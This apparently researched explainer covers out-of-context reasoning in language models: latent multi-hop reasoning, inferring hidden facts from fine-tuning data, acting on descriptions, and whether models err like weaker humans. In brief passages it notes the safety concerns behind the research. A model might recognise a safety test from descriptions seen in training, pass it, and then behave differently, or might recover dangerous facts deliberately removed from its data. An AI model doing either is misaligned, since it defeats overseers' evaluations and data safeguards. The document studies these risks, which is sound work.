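# Out-of-context reasoning and the reversal curse: do language models learn like weaker humans?

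## What is out-of-context reasoning, and what does it mean to treat a model as a weaker human?

Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a language model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but none of the reasoning steps appear in its context window. Results so far are uneven. Some models have identified a city that their training documents mention only under a meaningless label. Yet a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when a question starts from B, which researchers call the reversal curse. Both findings are relevant to the common habit of predicting what a language model will do by imagining a less capable person. This report calls that habit "the weaker-human model." No school of thought defends the view under that name, and few researchers would defend a strong form of it.

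### Training, weights and context

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a few hundred documents about an invented person. Predicting text includes no separate step for storing facts or drawing conclusions. If a model comes to do either, it is because the change in its weights improved its predictions.

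The weights normally stay fixed while people use the finished model, but the context varies. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, including the question, any document the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has already written. The model can therefore draw on information from the context or from the weights. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) contrasts models' strong generalisation when a task is in the context with their weaker generalisation from knowledge in the weights.

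Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each written step joins the context, so the next step can build on it. A model that must answer immediately has to reason inside the forward pass, the computation through the network that produces a token.

### Joining known facts and inferring hidden ones

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer from the research group Truthful AI, uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, and that reasoning is absent from the context. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it has to answer immediately and replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts internally, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year. If it first writes down the year,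 then the laureate, then the answer, it uses the same stored facts but reasons in context.

This is a two-hop question, which requires combining two separately learned facts. A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined them, because it may have seen the combination in its training data. Evans acknowledges that researchers often cannot be sure, and looks for combinations that nobody is likely to have written down. To rule this out more strictly, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models on invented facts, which no earlier text could contain, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models using only real facts, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Answering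 immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

In inductive out-of-context reasoning, a model has to infer a fact that no training document states. It infers this fact, called the latent, from many separate observations in the training data, and then uses it to answer new kinds of question. For example, a set of documents might give distances from "City 50337" to various named places without ever naming the city. If the model can say after training which country City 50337 is in, it has inferred a fact that was in none of the documents.

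The two kinds of reasoning may happen at different times. Evans assumes that two-hop reasoning happens in the forward pass, when the model is asked the question, whereas part of an inductive inference may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit its data. In an earlier talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) raised both possibilities for chains of deduction. A model might retrieve each premise in turn, or training might already have merged the premises into a single fact to retrieve. A model is very unlikely to retrieve a hundred premises in sequence within one forward pass, so a long chain would need some merging beforehand. Similarly, a person can put two facts together while reading, or only later, when somebody asks.

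### Two versions of the weaker-human model

The ability version is about what a finished model can do. In this version, models first master what people find easy, and they lack abilities that people lack. The learning version is about what a model gets from training. In this version, a model learns what a less able person would learn from the same material. One version could be right and the other wrong. For example, a model might do worst on the problems people find hardest, but have acquired its skills in a way that no person could.

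The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) describe something very close to the ability version in *Human Learning about AI*. Their "Ability Model", taken from the theory behind standardised tests, gives each agent one level of ability, θ, and each task one level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. To apply this to a machine, people must also assume that what is difficult for humans is difficult for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux call the Ability Model combined with this assumption "Human Projection".

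A language model would count against the ability version if it failed at tasks people find easy and also succeeded at tasks they find hard. Either result alone can be explained by imagining a weaker or stronger person. But when the same model does both, imagining a weaker person to explain its failure makes its success harder to explain, and vice versa.

The logistic curve, a standard choice in test theory, shows how strong this effect is. On that curve the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). Compare an agent's chance of failing the easy task and passing the hard one with its chance of the opposite, expected pattern. If the two results are independent once ability is fixed, the ratio of these chances is

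e^(θ − δ_hard) / e^(θ − δ_easy) = e^(−(δ_hard − δ_easy)).

The ability term cancels, so changing θ does not make the upside-down pattern any more likely relative to the expected one. If a candidate of average ability succeeds on one task 88% of the time and on another 12% of the time, the difficulty gap is about 4, and the upside-down pattern is about 55 times less likely than the expected one at any ability level. Luck could explain one such pair, but not a pattern that repeats across many questions.

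Someone defending the view that a model is like a weaker human can reply that people's abilities are uneven too. A strong chess player may be a terrible cook, and Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that a single ranking may fail when different agents excel at different types of task. A pair of results is therefore the strongest evidence against the view when both tasks seem to draw on the same skill. The hidden city and the reversal curse come fairly close, since both concern what a model can do with facts that its training documents imply but do not state in the form of the question.

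The two results are also a natural test of the learning version, which predicts that a model will pick up whatever an ordinary reader would pick up from the documents, perhaps less reliably, and will miss what a careful reader would miss. Failing to reverse a simple statement would contradict the first prediction, and identifying a city from scattered distances would contradict the second, provided that people find the reversal easy and the identification hard. That has to be checked with a fair comparison. A model trained on the documents should be compared with a person who studied them earlier, has put them away, and must answer at once without pencil and paper. A person with the documents open is more like a model that has them in its context.

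The ability version has a mixed record as a rough guide to which questions a model will get right. In August 2023 Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, against 67% for the average person, but it failed around a fifth of the problems regardless of how many people had missed them. Later studies with other models and tasks found that models do better on questions that are easier for humans. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, found higher accuracy on the cases that human experts judged less difficult. In the Dutch word puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), the model Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the items on which all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those on which all three were right.

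The evidence is weaker for the claim that models lack the abilities people lack. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. Three judgments are limited evidence of what people can't do, but models also fail where most people succeed. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) notes that systems built on language models answer over 90% of questions in a Japanese quiz competition, well above human performance, but occasionally miss questions that most people find easy. In one case, 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" and the model answered "torch". Such a profile is usually called "jagged", a word the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies to current systems because their capabilities vary so widely between tasks.

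### How people form expectations of models

Some experimental evidence suggests that people do reason about models in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how someone who has seen a model answer one question revises their estimate of how it will do on another, which they call the human generalization function. Respondents estimated the chance that a model would get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The survey covered 79 tasks and produced 18,972 judgments.

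For most random pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one did not change anyone's expectations about the other. The revisions people did make were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict from the text of the questions whether a revision would follow, scoring 0.81 where guessing scores 0.5. People seemed to adjust their expectations much as they would for a colleague. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not change expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers also changed expectations more than right ones did.

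These inferences were often wrong about the models of the time. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity but then got a basic arithmetic expression wrong. It also tracked the positions of players in a football match but failed a second puzzle with almost the same wording. *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), MIT's account of the research, reports that respondents were quite good at predicting how another person would answer a related question, but much worse at predicting how a model would.

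Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their answers matched what people would expect. GPT-4 scored highest when a user would rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, but lowest when a user would rely only on answers that seemed 99% certain (0.379, against 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca). That gap is small, and the study used BERT to estimate what people would expect. The models are also long out of date, so the study is better evidence about people than about what current models can do.

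Dreyfuss and Raux measured this projection more directly. They asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on the mathematics problems and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. In both groups, expected success fell as human difficulty rose, but about half as steeply for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success barely changed with human difficulty, so people still relied too much on the human comparison. The AI's presentation also mattered. In a separate experiment, 34% of participants gave every task, even those that people did better, to an AI with a name and a humanlike manner. Only 15% did so when the same AI appeared as a "black box".

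Later work suggests that the habit does not always determine what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid money to use the tool. If they were treating it as a person, mistakes on the simple diagrams should have lowered their bids more. The average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhuman pattern of errors as long as they can see the pattern, which was easy to do in this experiment. However, in a separate survey measure, participants' expectations of AI performance did fall further after the easy errors.

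The tests that researchers use also rely on this assumption. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that giving a model an exam written for people makes sense only if models misunderstand subjects in the same ways people do. Someone who can define a haiku can almost always recognise one, so an examiner need not test both. The researchers checked whether the same holds for seven models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

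## Can a model work out a hidden city or function from scattered examples?

A model can do this in simple cases, though not reliably. The main evidence comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks. The tasks are harmless versions of a safety problem in which a developer deletes a dangerous fact from a model's training data, but the model recovers it by combining hints left in many other documents.

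### The setup and the baseline

Each task starts from a latent, z, such as the fact that "City 50337" is Paris. One function, φ_T, produces training documents from z, and another, φ_E, produces test questions from the same z:

d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z).

For the hidden city, a question might ask what people eat there, although the training documents give only distances and contain nothing about French food. The model has to answer without seeing those documents or writing out any reasoning, so it can do well only if it learned z in training and can connect z with what it knew before. Apart from one part of the functions task, the researchers never trained a model on the types of question they used to test it.

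A correct answer could still be a lucky guess. A model asked to name an unknown city might say "Paris" simply because Paris is famous. For most free-form questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model gives a correct answer to the wrong question, by shuffling the codenames. Suppose there are n codenames, and p(i | j) is the probability that the model gives the answer for codename i when the question is about codename j. Then

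score = (1/n) Σᵢ p(i | i)

baseline = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i | j).

A model that says "Paris" every time gets the same result on both. If every answer is one of the n correct ones, the baseline is 1/n, which is 20% for five cities and about 5% for 19 functions. The baseline is lower, and easier to beat, if the model sometimes gives irrelevant answers. For multiple-choice questions about the cities, the researchers used the model before fine-tuning as the baseline. They could not do this for the free-form questions because the original model refused to answer most of them.

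### Finding a city from distances

In the Locations task, the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 statements, or 5,045 per hidden city. Nearly all the statements gave the hidden city's distance or compass direction from one of 500 known cities, in five wordings. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not infer the location from a nearby city. The researchers randomly raised or lowered each distance by up to 200 km to stop the model from matching distances it had memorised in pretraining. They converted about half of the distances to miles and rounded them all to the nearest hundred.

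One distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known city. The error and the rounding widen that circle into a band, because a distance stated in kilometres can be up to 250 km from the true one. The training data include statements that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. The table below adds two invented readings, for Cairo and Dakar, that the same procedure could have produced. The last three columns give approximate true distances in kilometres.

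| Known city | Stated distance | Possible true distance | Paris | London | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 16,900 | 16,650–17,150 | 16,960 | 16,990 | 16,750 |
| Santiago | 11,800 | 11,550–12,050 | 11,650 | 11,670 | 11,890 |
| Cairo | 3,200 | 2,950–3,450 | 3,210 | 3,510 | 3,210 |
| Dakar | 4,100 | 3,850–4,350 | 4,210 | 4,370 | 4,470 |

The readings for Sydney and Santiago fit Paris, London and Brussels. The Cairo reading rules out London but not Brussels, which is as far from Cairo as Paris is. The Dakar reading then rules out Brussels. With hundreds of readings, the errors also average out. The error in each reading has a standard deviation of about 120 km, so an ideal calculation from 500 independent distances in all directions would locate the city to within about 120 × √(2/500), or 8 km. (The 2 is needed because each distance fixes the position along only one line.) The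 documents therefore contain far more evidence than is needed to tell Paris from London.

GPT-3.5 was much less precise. When the researchers asked for distances to new cities more than 2,000 km away, its average error was 283 km. It did worse on closer cities, probably because it never had to produce small distances in training. Yet when asked which city a codename stood for, it named the correct one 56% of the time, and it could choose Paris over Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice. On questions about food, where the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct dish a probability of 57%. These questions require two hops, from the codename to a country and from the country to a dish.

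Two features of the task helped the model. Every training document and test question began by explaining that a GPS company had given real cities numerical codes, so the model didn't have to discover that City 50337 was a known city under another name. The hidden cities were also famous. When the researchers tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, favoring the more famous city even after they supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities that should have been enough to identify Ankara. Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 km apart, roughly as far as Paris and London, which the model could distinguish.

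### Writing down a function

The Functions task allows a much larger range of possible answers than the city task, where the answer is a fixed place on a map the model already knows. Each document is a short Python program that calls a function by a random six-letter name and prints the result. One program might show that the function turns 19 into 6, which fits both "subtract 13" and "divide by 3 and round down". Another program showing that the same function turns 30 into 10 would rule out "subtract 13".

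Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 96,000 such documents covering 19 functions, with inputs from −99 to 98. About half gave the output of one function for one input, or around 13 examples for each function and input. They then asked the model to define the functions in Python and ran its code to check the answers. The model defined most of the simple functions correctly, but had trouble with those that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2.

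Results varied widely between similar functions. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no ability to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, as if it had learned that the function adds a small number but not which number. Some codenames also caused errors. If one began with "py", the model sometimes returned what looked like a computer's memory address. The researchers suggest several explanations, including random variation between runs, but don't know which is right.

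To test whether the model could define only formulas it had seen many times in pretraining, together with examples of their outputs, the researchers trained it on 20 more functions that add or subtract constants of up to about 1,000. It did well even on x + 883, which few people are likely to have written about. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the interviewer objected that the model may only be attaching a new name to a function it can already represent. Evans, the senior researcher on the project, accepted that this could be part of the explanation. Even so, the model would still have to identify the right function from examples that never name it.

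The remaining half of the training documents, which were the exception to the rule about test questions, showed eight of the functions inside sums or applied one after another. The other eleven functions had appeared only alone. The researchers left out two of these, which return only true or false, and tested whether the model could combine the remaining nine in these ways. It beat the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting functions and by 6% when applying one to the output of another. The model could also work out an input from an output, which is relevant to the reversal curse.

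### Mixtures without a name

In both tasks so far, the model can link what it learns to a codename, but the Mixture of Functions task has none. In each run, the researchers chose two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder of x after division by 2. Each of the 6,000 training documents showed three inputs and their outputs from one of the two chosen functions. The documents didn't indicate which function was used or that there were two.

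GPT-3.5 learned to predict these documents almost perfectly. It did poorly at selecting the two functions from a list of all five, where an answer counted only if it included both and nothing else, but it still beat the baseline. It also did better than the original model at saying how many functions there were. To get these results, the researchers put a training-style prompt before the question, with the answers blanked out. In the interview, Evans called the mixture result "not that impressive" and said the experiment was meant to test the theory that a model needs a name for the hidden fact.

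The gap between those two performances matters for the learning version of the weaker-human model because a person who could predict the outputs of two simple functions almost perfectly could normally say what the functions were. GPT-3.5 had clearly learned something that let it make the predictions, but it could rarely describe what it had learned.

### Telling two biased coins apart

In the Coins task, each document records one flip of one of four coins with three-letter names, so a single document provides very little evidence about a coin's bias. Two coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. The biased coins land on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the runs and 80% in the other half. In the hardest test, the model must say which of these two numbers is correct.

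The number of flips needed follows from a standard calculation. Suppose an observer sees n flips of a coin that favours heads, and decides on 0.8 if the number of heads is above some threshold. A 0.7 coin gives 0.7n heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 × n), or 0.458√n. A 0.8 coin gives 0.8n heads on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4√n. To be wrong no more than 10% of the time with either coin, the observer needs the threshold to be 1.28 standard deviations above the first average and 1.28 below the second. The two averages are 0.1n apart, so

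0.1n = 1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4)√n,

which gives √n ≈ 11 and n ≈ 121. The threshold is then about 91 heads. Treutlein and colleagues got 122 by adding up the exact binomial probabilities, and 200 for 95% confidence, where the approximation gives 199.

The training set had 1,500 rows for each coin, which was again plenty of evidence. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 could tell which way a coin leaned, and bet accordingly, but it could not tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did both well. When choosing between 0.7 and 0.8, every copy of both models preferred 0.8, whichever was true. But the copies trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 copies and all eight GPT-4 copies.

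That is good evidence that the flips left a trace of the true bias in the weights. It is weaker evidence that a model knows the bias in the ordinary sense, since a user who asked one copy would get the answer "0.8" whether the coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8. Part of the problem may be that the models learned exaggerated biases in training. When they predicted flips, a 0.7 coin came up on its favoured side about 82% of the time and a 0.8 coin about 97%. If a model has learned 0.82, "0.8" is closer to what it learned than "0.7". The researchers rescored the tests using these exaggerated values and got no clear improvement. On the free-form version, GPT-4 scored higher and GPT-3.5 lower.

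### Solving for hidden bits

In the last task, Parity Learning, each of eight codenames stands for 0 or 1. Each document shows only whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. To take a smaller sum, if X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, then one or all three of the variables equal 1, which leaves four of the eight possible combinations. A person would treat the statements as simultaneous equations. After training on 32,000 documents, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in new ways, such as working out which of two words a program would print.

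Learning parities is known to be hard in general, but this version is fairly small, with only 256 possible combinations of values for its eight variables. The researchers also allowed a variable to appear more than once in the same sum. Two copies of a variable cancel out because they add either 0 or 2, which leaves the parity unchanged. By a short calculation, about 6% of the documents reduce to the value of one variable, so a model that learned the cancellation could start with these easier cases. For some tests, the researchers also had to show the model a few solved examples with other variables, because fine-tuning had made it tend to answer 0 or 1 to everything.

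### The same examples in the context

To test whether seeing the evidence in context works better than fine-tuning, Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 of the training documents, followed by the same questions. On average it did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task. It essentially failed to beat the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. It beat the baseline on the two function tasks, and in a few cases, such as applying one function to the output of another, it did better than the fine-tuned model.

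The comparison between fine-tuning and in-context learning was unequal. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 documents relevant to a single question, compared with at most 200 in the context. The researchers found little or no improvement between 10 and 200 examples, so they doubt that the number explains the difference, but they didn't try more than 200. They also didn't let the model reason in writing about the examples, as most people would with a list of distances. They had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, and didn't try to optimize the in-context version. With GPT-4o, a newer model, in-context results on Locations improved but remained below those from fine-tuning.

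If GPT-3.5 can't identify a city from 200 distances placed directly before the question, it is unlikely to identify it by recalling the distances from memory as it answers. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns the hidden fact during fine-tuning. The failure also makes it harder to dismiss the tasks as trivial pattern matching, at least for a model of GPT-3.5's ability.

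### Larger models and later tests

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both models. In Locations, it also did better on the training task, with an average error on distances of about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but did better on questions about the hidden fact, so the gain can't come only from fitting the data more closely. The researchers chose their training settings using GPT-3.5, which probably understates GPT-4's advantage.

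Two models from one company are a poor basis for predicting how larger ones will perform, especially since OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two differ. Evans made the same point in the interview, and guessed that future models might not be much better at these tasks. The researchers also repeated Parity Learning on two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with twelve times as many training documents. Both beat the baseline. The model with 8 billion weights was better at stating a variable's value, while the one with 70 billion was better at using variables in some of the programs.

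Few people have repeated the other tasks. Evans's March 2026 reading list has only four papers on inductive out-of-context reasoning. One is the original, and two are about traits and identities. The fourth is the closest to a replication. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran versions of Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They used a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. When they trained additions throughout the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation, the model showed almost no ability to infer the hidden fact. When they trained an addition to one well-chosen layer, it succeeded. For the function 3x + 2, which had given GPT-3.5 trouble, the model was highly accurate when the addition was to any of a range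 of early and middle layers.

Wang and colleagues think that training one layer probably works because it prevents overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to anything else. If so, a failure may reflect the training method more than the model. The original scores also call for caution, because the researchers could not see which training method OpenAI's service used.

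A different kind of test uses hidden places that the model has never heard of. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks from scratch on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as code numbers. The networks never saw a coordinate, but Park could recover the cities' map positions from the networks' internal activity with a simple linear formula. The network trained on all seven types of question had, in effect, assembled a world map from scattered measurements.

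Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned this network on one type of question at a time. Training on distances taught it to answer distance questions about the new cities but did not improve its answers to other types, even though distances in principle determine the cities' positions just as well as angles do. Training on angles helped with all types. This experiment is not a repeat of Locations, because its networks were far smaller than GPT-3.5 and had been trained only on geometry. The outcomes may differ because GPT-3.5 only had to connect a codename with Paris, which it had already learned much about, while Park's network had to represent new places.

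The ability also extends to pictures. In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues cut photographs of foods, animals and landmarks into 4, 16 or 64 pieces and labelled each piece with its photograph's code. They then fine-tuned several open models that accept both images and text. Each set had 20 photographs, and the researchers counted the wrong codes to which a model assigned a higher probability than the right one. Guessing would average 9.5.

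Every model did well when shown a whole photograph, with the right code's average rank better than 3 even in the worst case. A harder test gave only a name, such as "pizza" or "Eiffel Tower", and asked for the code. This test is closer to the hidden-city problem because the model has to connect the pieces with a concept it already has. Most models still beat guessing, but they seldom ranked the right code high enough to produce it. With 64 pieces, most models did about as well as guessing on foods and animals.

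Some of this success could come from pieces that reveal the answer, such as one showing a cat's whole face. Zhou and colleagues removed the pieces that a model could already recognise and trained it on the rest, and it still did clearly better than guessing. Within a family of models, those with around 10 billion weights generally did best. The smallest failed the test with names, and the largest often did no better than the medium-sized ones. The researchers suspect that large models overfit. These results and the mixed Llama 3 results make it doubtful that the ability simply grows with size.

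### What researchers expected

In the interview, Evans said that most of the results had surprised him. Before the experiments, he had informally asked various alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, whether a model could do this kind of reasoning. He said that for most of the results they had answered no, which is some evidence that specialists do not predict language models' abilities well.

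As a poll, this is very weak. Evans didn't say how many people he asked, how he chose them, exactly what he asked or how many gave each answer. He was one of the people responsible for the work, and he described the answers only after the results were out. He said he would like harder evidence that the findings were surprising. Even a careful poll with the same outcome wouldn't show why the researchers answered as they did. Some may have been imagining a person who reads thousands of distances one at a time and remembers none of them. Others may have had technical doubts about what fine-tuning on such narrow data could teach a model.

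## Can a model act on a description when it has seen no examples?

Models can act on a description without seeing examples, although the first ones tested did it badly. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on statements such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German", then asked them questions under the name Pangolin. The training documents contained no example of Pangolin answering anything, yet some models replied in German. This is the reverse of the hidden-city task, because the documents state the fact and the model has to turn it into behaviour.

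The researchers were interested in this because it could affect safety testing. Pretraining data include papers that describe how developers test models. A model that could act on those descriptions might recognise a test the first time it was given one, pass it, and behave differently afterwards.

### Seven invented chatbots

Pangolin was one of seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Of the other six, one gave wrong answers, one gave the opposite of an adjective, and one replied to a country's name with its international calling code. Another picked out a name from the question, another stated the question's sentiment, and the last always replied "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers asked 100 questions per chatbot and averaged the scores. The test prompt named the chatbot but did not mention its task.

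They first fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to errors in the automatic marking of one task. They then had ChatGPT write 300 different versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%. Adding descriptions and worked examples of three other chatbots improved accuracy on the original seven only when the training set also contained paraphrases.

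Berglund and colleagues don't know why paraphrases matter so much. A likely reason is that a model can predict 300 identical sentences by memorising one string of words, but the easiest way to predict 300 different sentences may be to store what they have in common. A less able person might also need to hear an instruction several times, but would hardly need hundreds of wordings, and would usually have some idea how to follow a simple instruction they could recite. The models, however, were much worse at acting on the descriptions than at recalling them, which even the smallest learned to do almost perfectly in response to new prompts.

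Part of the gap is easy to explain in human terms. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code can't give it, however well it has learned its instructions, and the smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. Accuracy rose with size across four GPT-3 models and two LLaMA-1 models. All of these are now very old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current systems. The tasks were also familiar. GPT-3 had seen plenty of German in pretraining, so it only had to learn that Pangolin uses it.

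A small change in behaviour can still have large effects if later training builds on it. In a further experiment, the researchers took LLaMA-7B models that had learned the descriptions and trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The prompt asked Pangolin, in English, for a film review. The score for a reply y was

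R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × German(y),

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1, and German is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. Models whose documents had left out Pangolin learned to write glowing reviews and levelled off at a score of 0.94. They never discovered the bonus for German. Models that had learned about Pangolin averaged 9.16, and after 500 training steps 88% of their replies were in German. The description had presumably made German replies just common enough for the scoring program to reward some. After this training, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit had become detached from the description that started it.

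### Joining two separate facts

In a harder version of the chatbot test, the prompt named only the maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant". To answer in German, a model had to combine "Latent released Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German", which appeared in different documents. The best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B. With one wording of the prompt, though, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts. The researchers first noticed the reversal curse during this project.

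Later experiments on invented facts were less encouraging. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 sets of facts in the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models from 2024 on these facts (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained only on the separate facts, in 30 wordings each, and kept the combined question for the test.

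The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and usually answered the combined question correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. A person who knew both facts and had just practised hundreds of questions of the same form would be unlikely to fail every time.

One possible cause is the order in which the model stores facts. Information passes through a model's layers once, from first to last. If the fact about Russ's marriage sits in a later layer than the fact about Hay's birthplace, the model retrieves the name "Hay" only after passing the layer that holds the birthplace. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so this alone should leave accuracy at around 50%. The researchers tested the idea anyway by training the marriages into the early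 layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. They also tried rewarding the model for having "Hay" in its internal activity partway through the question, and that failed too.

The researchers guess that the model learns "Hay" in two unconnected roles. It has to produce the name in one document and start from it in the other, and the internal pattern that works for producing a name may not work for looking up a fact about it. This would explain why written reasoning helps, since the model produces the name and then reads it back as text. Llama 3 8B also did better than chance when both facts were in the same training document or both were in the prompt.

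The model also did better when one of the facts was real. The researchers trained it on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked about real attributes of Scala, such as its release year. Across 17 such datasets, it correctly answered questions about the invented fact over 99% of the time, questions about the real fact about 65% of the time, and questions combining the two about 20% of the time. Even allowing for the real facts it got wrong, it made the connection only about 30% of the time. The hidden-city questions about food were also of this kind. Balesni, Korbak and Evans don't know why one real fact helps so much. Perhaps the model has already seen "Scala" in pretraining both as the object of a fact and as the subject of one, so fine-tuning has to add only one new link.

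Newer models do far better with two real facts. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34% in late 2025. Gemini's scores were that high partly because Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which added no information but gave the model more computation before it had to answer. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 got only 17% of two-hop questions right. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

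| Facts to be joined | Models | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts, separate documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Chance |
| One invented, one real | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |
| Two real facts | GPT-4 | 9.7% |
| Two real facts | Opus 4 | 31% |
| Two real facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% |

The rows use different questions, so they are only roughly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also can't be turned off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. Even so, the rise from GPT-4 is large, and the experiments with invented names don't establish that language models can't join facts internally. Running the invented-fact test on newer models would show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the facts.

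An earlier negative result needs the same caution. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that several models of the time were poor at combining facts they had been trained on, even when those facts were next to each other in training. Training on examples of the reasoning didn't help much. Training a model to retrieve the facts explicitly helped it recall attributes of a thing but not relations between things, so Hu and colleagues attribute the failures more to retrieval than to reasoning. They also found that knowledge transferred poorly from one language to another.

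### When descriptions and examples disagree

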